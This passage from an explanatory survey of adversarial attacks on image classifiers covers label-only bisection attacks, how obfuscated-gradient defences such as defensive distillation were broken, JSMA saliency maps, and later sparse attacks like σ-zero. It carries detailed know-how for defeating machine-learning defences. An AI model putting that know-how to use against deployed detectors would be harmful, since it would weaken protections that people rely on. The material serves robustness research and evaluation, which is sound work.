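where q is the norm dual to p. In the linear example under L-infinity, this gives 2/7 at once, which is exactly right. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, starts with an unlimited budget so that no constraint interferes with the first steps. After its first success, FMN cuts the budget by a small percentage when the current point is misclassified and raises it by the same percentage when it isn't. The budget after a cut is never larger than the best result so far. The percentage shrinks over the run, so the swings across the boundary die down.

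A single run of FMN or FAB can estimate robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) at every perturbation budget, while PGD requires a separate run for each.

DDN and FMN may never find an error when they start from the original image, because a larger budget doesn't help if the gradient points in a direction that doesn't lead to one. FMN can also start from an image of another class, or of the target class for a targeted attack. It then stores a misclassified point before the gradient search begins and replaces it only with misclassified points closer to the original image, so it is guaranteed to return a misclassified input.

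### Starting from an error

FMN uses bisection to get from the starting image to the boundary, and most black-box attacks that have access only to labels also rely on it. Let a be the original image, which the network classifies correctly, and b any misclassified input. The attacker tests the point halfway between them. If the network misclassifies that point, it replaces b. Otherwise, it replaces a. The attacker repeats this as many times as they like and keeps b.

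The final b is always misclassified, because it was misclassified at the start and only a misclassified point can replace it. This argument works for any network that always gives the same output for the same input. It doesn't require a gradient, a smooth network or a boundary of any particular shape. The same argument covers targeted attacks if "misclassified" is replaced with "labelled t". The midpoints also stay within the limits on pixel values, since each pixel lies between two valid values.

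In the one-component example, bisection between 1 and 2.5 tests 1.75 (correct), 2.125 (misclassified), 1.9375 (correct) and 2.03125 (misclassified). After four tests, the result is within 0.1 of the last point found to be correctly classified. Each test halves the interval, so 20 tests reduce it to less than a millionth of its original length.

But a small gap between a and b doesn't mean that b is close to the original. Suppose that, along the line from the original at 0 to the starting image at 10, the network errs between 0.1 and 0.3 and again from 4 onwards. Bisection tests 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, and closes in on 4 without ever testing a point between 0.1 and 0.3.

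The direction of the line can also be poor. If the line makes an angle θ with the shortest route to a flat boundary at distance 0.4, it crosses the boundary at distance 0.4/cos θ. That is 0.8 at 60 degrees and about 23 at 89 degrees, if pixel values have no limits. Bisection along one line can't correct the direction, so an attack needs a way to improve it.

The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues searches for the smallest change that causes an error by taking small random steps. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes it as a random walk along the decision boundary that needs very many queries because it searches blindly.

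HopSkipJump estimates a useful direction before each move. From a point on the boundary, it tries many small random changes and records which of them produce a label the attacker wants. It uses these results to average the changes, so that the sideways parts cancel out and the average points approximately at right angles to the boundary. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes this as estimating the gradient of the margin without access to the margin. The attack moves in this direction, deeper into the misclassified region, then returns to the boundary by bisecting between the new point and the original, and repeats the process. Estimating the direction uses most of the queries.

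Several successors use geometry to save queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes one, the Curvature-Aware Geometric black-box Attack (CGBA), which searches along a semicircle between the original and a known boundary point. If the boundary is flat and the semicircle lies in the right plane, it meets the boundary again at the point closest to the original. CGBA chooses the plane by estimating the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In the linear example, the change (0.5, 0, 0) reaches the boundary. A semicircle from (0, 0, 0) to this change, bending towards negative values of the second component, passes through (0.32, −0.24, 0), the smallest L2 change. Points on the arc between the two boundary points are misclassified and the rest are correctly classified, so bisection along the semicircle finds the smallest change.

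TtBA, a more recent successor, combines its current search direction with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and uses the boundary's curvature to detect when it is stuck in a local minimum. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* rates it as the most efficient of the attacks that estimate the perpendicular direction.

Other attacks treat the choice of direction as the whole problem. For a direction v of length 1, they define

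g(v) = the smallest r > 0 such that the network misclassifies x + r·v,

and look for the v with the smallest g(v). In the linear example, g is 0.5 along (1, 0, 0), about 0.67 along (0, −1, 0), and 0.4 along (0.8, −0.6, 0). The attacker measures g by bisection, which may miss the first crossing if the ray crosses the boundary several times. Every finite measurement still comes with a misclassified input. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds acceleration techniques to this search and can also use what the attacker learns from a different network. *GuidedRay* (2026) is a version for targeted attacks that needs no second network, only labels and some reference images of the target class.

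All these label-only attacks guarantee misclassification in advance if they start from a misclassified input and keep the closest misclassified input found so far. More queries can only bring the result closer to the original image, but an attacker who stops early may be left with an image that still looks like the starting input.

### Why a search fails when a small change exists

All of these searches can get stuck in a local minimum. Pintor and colleagues describe such a point as lying on the boundary, where the direction that would deepen the error is exactly opposite to the direction that would shorten the perturbation, so no small step improves the result. Another part of the boundary may be closer to the original input, but the gradient doesn't show where it is.

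Restarting from random points helps. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under L1, average robust accuracy was 33.3% with 10 restarts of FAB and 29.5% with 100. The networks were the same, so the difference is entirely due to adversarial examples that the shorter search missed. Running different attacks also helps if they don't share a weakness. In one of 30 L2 comparisons, Carlini and Wagner's attack left robust accuracy 65 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

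A search can also fail because the gradient carries no information. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, can cause this by accident. It divides a network's logits by a temperature, typically 100, during training and removes the division afterwards. The logits are then about 100 times larger than usual, so the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class, and the gradient of the loss becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Attacks that follow this gradient cannot move from their starting point.

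Distillation's designers had reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the logits directly and succeeded on every image. On MNIST with random target classes, distillation raised the average L2 change only from 1.76 to 2.2, so adversarial examples were nearly as close to the original images as before.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this problem was. It examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the budget its designers had set. The other two defences used adversarial training.

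Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence obfuscates gradients, and they found a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A change to 0.69 leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero. The attack computes the network's output as usual but pretends, when computing gradients, that the code rises smoothly.
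- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount. One sample is misleading, so the attack averages the gradient over many.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence runs a long computation before classifying, for example to clean up the image. The attack rewrites the problem in other variables, or treats the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients.

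The first of these remedies reduced accuracy under attack from 80% to 30% for a CIFAR-10 network that combined adversarial training with the pixel code, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Accuracy was 47% with adversarial training alone, so adding the code had made the network easier to attack. Averaging reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero for the random resizing defence on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was still 55% for the partially broken defence on MNIST.

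A network's gradients may be unreliable if a one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, or if random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses. Another sign is a black-box attack beating a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Athalye and colleagues caution that gradients may be unreliable even when none of these signs appear.

FAB and DeepFool use the direction of the logits' gradient but not its length, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect them. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD on the usual loss left robust accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million, which doesn't change any label, brought it down to 12.9%, and a larger step size to 2.5%. FAB brought it down to 0.3% without any adjustment.

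Label-only attacks don't use the network's gradients, so hiding the gradients doesn't affect them. Random defences do affect them, because bisection relies on each point always getting the same label, and a randomised network may misclassify a point once and classify it correctly at the next query. When Athalye and colleagues tested random resizing, they dealt with this by counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

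## How does a saliency map choose which components to change?

The searches described so far may change every component of an input. An attacker who wants to change only a few, which keeps the L0 norm small, has to choose which ones. The L0 norm has no useful gradient to guide this choice, because it only counts the components that changed.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The attack measures how strongly each component affects each class, changes the most useful components as far as they can go, and then measures again. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lists JSMA among the first methods for finding adversarial examples with few changed pixels. JSMA is a white-box attack, but it doesn't need the network's training data.

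Changing only a few components can matter even more when the input isn't an image. Papernot and colleagues give the example of malware, whose files are harder to alter than images. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies JSMA to detectors that monitor industrial equipment for anomalies.

### The forward derivative

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The fast gradient sign method keeps the loss but takes its derivative with respect to each input component. JSMA drops the loss as well and uses the derivative of every class output F_j with respect to every input component x_i:

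∂F_j(x) / ∂x_i, for every class j and every component i.

Papernot and colleagues call this table the forward derivative, though its usual name in mathematics is the Jacobian. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and ten possible classes, it holds 7,840 numbers, while the gradient of the loss holds 784. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the table's ten rows, so an attacker can compute the gradient from the table but can't work backward to recover the table.

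The calculation starts at the first hidden layer and works towards the output. Each neuron's derivative is the weighted sum of the derivatives of the neurons that feed into it, multiplied by the slope of its own activation function at the current input. This works for any network without loops that uses differentiable activation functions.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, with inputs and output rounded to 0 or 1. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The second input rounds to 0 in both cases, so the correct answer is 0 for both, and changing that input by 0.06 is enough to cause an error. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input peaks sharply in this area and is small wherever either input is close to 0.

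### Turning derivatives into a score

Suppose the attacker wants class t. Two numbers describe the effect of raising component i:

aᵢ = ∂F_t/∂xᵢ, and bᵢ = the sum of ∂F_j/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t.

Raising the component helps if a is positive, so the target's output rises, and b is negative, so the other outputs fall in total. The increasing map therefore gives component i the score

Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ|, or 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0.

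The decreasing map finds components to lower, so its conditions are the other way round:

Sᵢ = |aᵢ| · bᵢ, or 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0.

In the three-component example, suppose the target's score has weights (2, −1.5, 0) and the only other class has weights (−2, 1.5, 0), so the difference between them has the same weights as before, (4, −3, 0). The increasing map is then (4, 0, 0) and the decreasing map is (0, 2.25, 0), so each map gives a nonzero score to only one of the two useful components.

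Multiplying a (the change in the target) by the size of b (the change in the others) favours components that do some of both. A component that raises the target by 10 and lowers the others by 0.1 scores 1, while one that raises the target by 2 and lowers the others by 2 scores 4, even though the first would widen the gap by 10.1 and the second by only 4. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) replaced the product with a − b, and their version of the attack succeeded slightly more often.

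### Why pixels come in pairs

Very few single pixels meet both sign conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels. They sum a and b separately over each pair and apply the conditions to the two totals.

In the paper's example, one pixel strongly raises the target (a = 5), but the map rejects it because it also raises the other classes very slightly (b = 0.1). The map also rejects a pixel that strongly lowers the other classes (b = −6), because it lowers the target a little (a = −0.5). Together the two pixels have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups could offset more of these flaws, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

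### The loop

The version for digits repeats these steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that are still available and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Add a fixed amount θ to both pixels. With θ = +1 they become fully white, and with θ = −1 fully black.
4. Remove a changed pixel from the available ones if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image.

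The loop stops when the network outputs the target class, the number of steps reaches a limit, or no pixels are left. Only the first is a success, so the attacker has to check which one occurred. The attack's reference implementation, described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), returns this information along with the image and the number of components changed.

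The attacker limits the changes to a percentage Υ of the image's pixels. Each step changes two of the 784 pixels, so the maximum number of steps is 784 · Υ / (2 · 100), rounded down. For Υ = 14.5, this gives 56.84, so the attacker can take at most 56 steps and change 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1 because smaller values changed more pixels. Smaller values can still suit an attacker who wants to minimize a different norm. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) changed pixels in steps of 0.1, by at most 0.5 in total for each pixel. This attack changed more pixels, but the L2 norm of the change was smaller.

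### Before or after the softmax?

The formulas above are written for the network's output probabilities. In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues used the derivatives of the logits instead and got better results. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which make the map less accurate.

Using probabilities or logits also changes what the map measures. Probabilities add up to 1, so any rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others, and b is −a. The two sign conditions then become one, and the score is a². The map ranks pixels by how fast they raise the target's probability, and the best pair is the two best single pixels. With logits, a and b can vary separately. The conditions then exclude many pixels, and searching over pairs can find combinations that no ranking of single pixels would reveal.

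But logits also have a weakness, because b counts every other class equally, including those with no chance of being predicted. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, the target class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01, and every other class zero. The attacker gains nothing by lowering the logits of classes whose probability is already zero, but the map still gives a higher score to components that lower them.

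This can send the attack the wrong way. The target's log-probability changes at the rate

∂ log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ,

where Z stands for the logits and the sum runs over the other classes k. Suppose that, in this network, raising some pixel increases the target's logit at a rate of 1 and class 1's at a rate of 3, and lowers the logit of some hopeless class at a rate of 10. Then a = 1 and b = 3 − 10 = −7, so the pixel meets both conditions and scores 7. The target's log-probability changes at a rate of 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.99, so its probability falls. Combey and colleagues fix this by weighting each class's derivative by its probability.

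The attack can also skip a useful pixel. Carlini and Wagner point out that if changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack doesn't change it, even though the least likely class would still have almost no probability. They found it perhaps surprising that the version of the attack that uses logits works at all.

Later tests don't support the claim that logits are generally better. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions on undefended networks and counted only the easiest-to-reach target class for each image. On MNIST, the probability version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version 52.0. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 15.5 and 42.2. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, probabilities did better on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10.

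Defensive distillation reverses the ranking, because it makes the derivatives of the probabilities vanish. Wiyatno and Xu found that, on distilled networks, the probability version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST digits and the logit version that brightens pixels succeeded on all of them. Carlini and Wagner had reported that both versions failed on such networks. Counting only the easiest target may explain part of the disagreement.

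### What happened on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that classified 99.41% of MNIST test digits correctly. They began with ten images, one of each digit, and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, with no limit on how many pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, whether the attack could only brighten pixels or only darken them.

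With brightening, these attempts changed between 2 and 108 pixels, so all of them would have fitted within the limit of 112 that the larger experiment used. Ten images are simply too few to reveal an occasional failure. If each attempt failed independently with a probability of 2.9%, the rate in the larger experiment, 90 attempts would all succeed about 7% of the time. (Attempts on the same image aren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

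The larger experiment used 30,000 digits, with 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. Nine targets per digit gave 270,000 attempts, each limited to 56 steps of brightening. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts, and success rates for the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor.

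About 7,800 attempts failed. Papernot and colleagues report that raising the limit on how many pixels could change didn't improve the success rate significantly. In their study with human participants, recognition dropped once more than 14.29% of pixels had changed.

Darkening pixels worked much less well on a larger sample. In 9,000 attempts it succeeded 64.7% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any class. Another reason may be that most of a digit's pixels are already black, which leaves far fewer to darken than to brighten.

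### Which digits resisted

The attack failed more often with some digits than others. With brightening, 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Much of this pattern is probably because brightening can only add white to the image. A 1 has few strokes, so the attack can add more to make another digit, but it can't erase parts of a 0 to leave a 1.

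Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. The hard pairs needed more changes before the network stopped choosing the original digit. After that, all pairs needed a similar number of further changes to reach the target.

To compare pairs of digits, they define the hardness of turning source class s into target class t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. Each limit gives one point on a curve of ε against τ, and H is approximately the area under this curve.

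Suppose three limits give success rates of 0%, 50% and 90%, with 1%, 3% and 5% of pixels changed on average. The area is 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.6%. If the success rate for another pair rose to 50% in the same way but then stopped rising, its area would be only 1%, so it would look easier to attack even though fewer attacks on it succeed. If no attempt succeeded, the hardness would be zero. The measure is therefore only useful for comparing pairs that reach similar success rates.

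Hardness can only be computed after thousands of attacks. The adversarial distance is meant to predict it from a single map:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of components with a positive score) / (number of components).

If 78 of 784 pixels have a positive score before the attack starts, the adversarial distance is about 0.90. A value close to 1 means that few pixels push the network towards the target, so the attack should be difficult. Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels rather than single pixels, and averaged the distance over 1,000 samples for each pair of classes. The averages showed a pattern similar to that of the hardness values, but they judged this by comparing two shaded grids and give no figure for the agreement. They also suggest measuring a network's robustness by its smallest adversarial distance over many images and targets.

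The adversarial distance has a serious gap as a measure of robustness because it counts the useful components without measuring how useful they are. In the three-component example, only the first component has a positive score in the increasing map, so the distance is 2/3. If all the weights were 100 times larger and the margin were still 2, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary would shrink from 0.4 to 0.004, but the adversarial distance would still be 2/3.

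Papernot and colleagues also tried two ways to defend the network. They retrained it with 18,000 adversarial examples added to the training digits, after which the attack's success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. They then found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in altered digits than in unaltered ones. A program could use this to detect the attack, but they warn that it may not work beyond digits.

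### Why a greedy choice guarantees neither success nor a minimum

JSMA is greedy. At each step it changes the pair of pixels that looks best, and it never undoes a change. Papernot and colleagues describe it as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". It isn't guaranteed to find a misclassified input, or to use the fewest possible changes when it does.

A saliency map attack can fail even on a linear classifier. Suppose the original is (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), as in the earlier example, the margin is 2, and every component must stay between 0 and 1. The increasing map selects the first component, which can rise by 0.2 and gain 0.8. No other component has a positive score, so the attack stops there. The decreasing map selects the second component, which can fall by 0.5 and gain 1.5, and then that attack stops too. Making both changes would gain 2.3, enough to produce an adversarial example,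 but neither attack can make both because one only increases components and the other only decreases them.

JSMA can also succeed with more changes than necessary. Suppose raising the second component instead gains 3 per unit, and the original is (0.8, 0, 0.5). Choosing one component at a time, JSMA starts with the first because it has the larger weight, and raises it to 1. This gains only 0.8, so JSMA then raises the second to 1, which gains another 3. Changing the second component alone would have been enough, but JSMA ignores how much room each component has to rise, and it doesn't undo the first change once that change is unnecessary.

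In a deep network, a derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, but JSMA moves a pixel all the way to white or black. In the AND network at (1, 0), the derivative with respect to the second input is small, yet raising that input to 1 switches the output from 0 to 1, which is correct because both inputs are now 1. In a larger network, JSMA would give a component like this a low score even if changing it fully would reach the target. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes a similar objection to several later attacks, which rely on a linear approximation for changes so large that the approximation can fail.

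### The cost of searching over pairs

An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels. The number falls slightly at each step as pixels become unavailable, so a run of 56 steps scores about 15 million pairs. This amount of computation is manageable, and Combey and colleagues report that the standard implementation made nine adversarial digits in two seconds on a laptop with two processor cores.

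The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. The ImageNet photographs that Carlini and Wagner used have 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 components. That gives about 36 billion pairs for a single step, over 100,000 times as many as for a digit. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ operations per step, or about 69 billion, which amounts to counting each pair in both orders. Calculating the derivatives takes little computation by comparison. The attack needs only the derivative of the target's output and the derivative of the sum of all outputs, because subtracting the first from the second gives b.

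Carlini and Wagner report a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet because its search over pairs of components required too much computation to run. They add that the success rate drops dramatically without pairs.

Their shorter paper had found a case where single pixels were enough. There, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled MNIST network by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature, applying the softmax, and picking the pixel with the largest value of

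2 · ∂F_t/∂x_p − Σ ∂F_j/∂x_p,

where F now stands for the probabilities after this division and the sum runs over all ten classes. Searching one pixel at a time didn't reduce the success rate, and it took several hundred times less work. The algebra explains why. Probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is always zero, and the formula picks whichever pixel raises the target's probability fastest. Pairs have no flaws to repair in this case. With logits they do, which may be why removing pairs did so much damage in the later tests, although Carlini and Wagner don't say which version they tried.

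This attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of images on the distilled network and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds more until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner designed an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and removes permission from one pixel after another:

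1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed to change.
2. For each of these pixels, multiply the amount it changed by the gradient of the penalty at the altered image. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and fix it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last image that succeeded.

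Fixing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient to estimate its effect, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels at the end. To save time, each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one.

This avoids two of JSMA's weaknesses, because pixels can move up or down by any amount and each run of the L2 attack can readjust all the pixels that are still allowed to change. But this search is also greedy, because a pixel never becomes available again once it is fixed. Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", because fixing different pixels earlier might have left fewer at the end. The search may also end too soon if the L2 attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists.

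The table gives the average number of changes in the tests. The success rate is 100% for every entry except JSMA with logits on the hardest MNIST target, where it is 98%.

| Attack | MNIST: easiest target | MNIST: random target | MNIST: hardest target | CIFAR-10: easiest target | CIFAR-10: random target | CIFAR-10: hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
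| JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

With random targets on MNIST, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as necessary, and possibly more, since 16 may not be the minimum. With logits, it changed 56 pixels on average, well above the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported. The two averages came from different networks and were calculated differently. The 32-pixel average left out every attempt that needed more than 112 pixels, while the 56-pixel average included them. Against the hardest target, JSMA with logits needed 180 pixels on average, far above the 112-pixel limit.

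Carlini and Wagner also used their attack on ImageNet and describe it as the first published targeted L0 attack to succeed there. It reached a random target class on every photograph and changed 410 pixels on average, or about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for MNIST. Reaching the class with the lowest predicted probability required changing 5,200 pixels.

The better results take more computation. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimized version of JSMA, which ran 50 times faster than the standard JSMA code.

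Both teams also ran their attacks on a black image. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to produce one image for each digit class, and people could clearly recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable. Some of the pixels that JSMA added made the target digit visible to people but weren't necessary for the network to classify the image as that digit.

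## Do later sparse attacks still need saliency maps?

JSMA usually reaches its target, but it changes more pixels than necessary, and its search over pairs of pixels takes too long on large photographs. Some later sparse attacks, which also try to change few components, keep JSMA's scores and fix specific faults in them. Others rank pixels differently or don't rank them at all.

### Repairing the score

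Weighted JSMA, by Combey and colleagues, weights each class's derivative by its probability. Their Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by the distance the component can still move. In the earlier example with the original (0.8, 0, 0.5), JSMA changed one component more than necessary because it started with the component that had the larger weight. That component can gain only 0.8 before it reaches its limit, while the second can gain 3, so Taylor JSMA starts with the second and needs no other change. Combey and colleagues report that both versions are faster and more effective than the original JSMA.

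JSMA also requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA removes both choices and succeeds if the image gets any wrong label. At each step, it scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions. It then changes the best-scoring pair to make the corresponding class more likely if that class is wrong, or less likely if it is the true class.

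When the attacks used probabilities, Maximal JSMA changed slightly fewer pixels than JSMA with brightening on MNIST (an average of 14.1 compared with 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 compared with 15.5). Both attacks succeeded on every image. However, the JSMA averages count only the easiest target class, which an attacker can find only by trying all nine, while Maximal JSMA needs a single run. With logits, Maximal JSMA had a larger advantage, changing 15.3 pixels instead of 52.0 on MNIST and 25.7 instead of 42.2 on CIFAR-10.

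All of these versions still search over pairs of pixels. Maximal JSMA repeats the search for ten classes, which takes about 3 million scores per step for a digit image. This adds to the computation that prevented JSMA from being used on ImageNet.

### Following the largest slope

The 2019 attack SparseFool builds on DeepFool's idea of treating the boundary as flat. Croce and Hein point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that SparseFool actually minimises the L1 norm, which avoids the hard problem of choosing the best set of components.

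For a linear classifier, the L1 problem is solved by changing the component with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then moving on to the next largest. JSMA failed on the original (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) because it could not raise some components while lowering others. This method raises the first component by 0.2, which gains 0.8, and lowers the second by 0.4, which gains the remaining 1.2. For a deep network, SparseFool uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, solves the L1 problem for a flat approximation of the boundary there, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

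The weights in this calculation are the slopes of the margin between two classes, so SparseFool still uses a simple kind of saliency map. But it assigns each component a single number, whose sign gives the direction, and doesn't need to search over pairs.

### Testing pixels instead of differentiating

The attack that Croce and Hein propose, CornerSearch, tests large changes directly instead of predicting their effect from derivatives:

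1. For each pixel of a colour image, make eight copies of the image, each with that pixel set to one of the eight extreme colours (every colour value 0 or 1). For a greyscale image, make one copy with the pixel black and one with it white.
2. Run all the copies through the network. If one is misclassified, stop.
3. For each wrong class, rank the single-pixel changes by how far they move that class's logit ahead of the true class's. Make one more ranking for errors of any kind.
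4. Draw two changes at random from the top 100 of a ranking, apply both, and test the result. Do this 1,000 times for each ranking.
5. If nothing works, draw three changes at a time, then four, up to a limit of 50.

The attack is more likely to draw changes near the top of the list. With N changes, it draws the one ranked i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so the best of 100 is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. Each draw is independent, so the attack can't get stuck because of an early mistake, as JSMA can.

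CornerSearch doesn't use gradients, but it needs the logits, so an attacker who sees only labels can't run it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it tests 8,192 images in the first step alone, and another 490,000 if it fails at every size. It can fail or change more pixels than necessary, because the best combination may never come up or may include a pixel outside the top 100.

Pixels with extreme colours stand out, so Croce and Hein also built a version that confines changes to places where they should be hard to see. For each pixel, it computes the standard deviation of the values of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then does the same with the two vertical neighbours. It takes the smaller result, s, and allows a greyscale pixel to change by at most κ√s, where κ sets the overall strength. With s = 0.04 and κ = 0.8, the limit is 0.16. If the values don't vary in one of the two directions,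 as along a straight horizontal or vertical edge, the pixel can't change. In colour images, the limit is also proportional to the pixel's own value, and the three colour values change together so that the hue stays roughly the same.

The limit makes the attack less sparse and less successful. For one ImageNet photograph, the share of changed pixels rose from 0.05% to 2.7%. Croce and Hein report a success rate of 50–70% on standard networks. They call the changes "imperceivable" based on example pictures, but experiments with viewers would be needed to confirm this.

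Sparse-RS, a black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, does not rank pixels. It starts with a random set of pixels, fixed in number, and repeatedly swaps some of them for others at random. It keeps a swap if the network's scores move towards an error.

### σ-zero: making the count smooth

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, went back to gradients. Their attack, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces the L0 norm with a smooth approximation:

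Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each term is close to 1 for a large change and close to 0 for a tiny one. A change of 0.5 gives 0.996, a change of 0.1 gives 0.91, and a change of 0.01 gives 0.09. The slope peaks at a change of 0.018, where it is over a thousand times steeper than at 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost alone, which is what an attacker who wants few changes needs.

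σ-zero minimises the sum of this count, divided by the number of components, and a penalty for correct classification. The penalty is the true class's lead over the strongest other class plus 1, and it falls to zero once the network errs. The extra 1 has no slope. While the label is correct, the attack mainly works towards an error, and afterwards it only tries to reduce the number of changes. This removes the search over the constant c that slows down Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

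The attack starts from the original image and repeats these steps, 1,000 times in the main tests:

1. Compute the gradient of the sum and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move against the gradient, with a step size that starts at 1 and shrinks over the run. Trim the image to valid values.
3. Undo every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ by 0.01 times the step size if the network now errs, and lower it by the same amount if not.
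5. If the network errs and fewer components have changed than in the best result so far, save the image.

Undoing small changes is necessary because the smooth count leaves many components with near-zero changes, and the true L0 norm counts each of them in full.

The linear example with the original (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) shows how the threshold adapts. The first step raises the first component by 0.2, the most it can rise, and lowers the second by 0.5. The threshold undoes the change of 0.2, and the remaining change gains only 1.5 of the required 2. The threshold falls by about 0.01, and the same thing happens again. After about a dozen steps the threshold is below 0.2, so both changes remain and together gain 2.3. σ-zero has found an adversarial example with two changed components, the fewest possible.

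The method returns a misclassified image if it finds one and an infinite distance otherwise, so success isn't guaranteed in advance. But Cinà and colleagues report that its success rate consistently reached 100% when the attack could change enough components. They compared it with 11 other sparse attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 18 networks and making almost 450 comparisons in total. They report that it succeeded more often than the other attacks, changed fewer components and took less time, with the same σ, τ and step size throughout.

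### Saliency as a place to search

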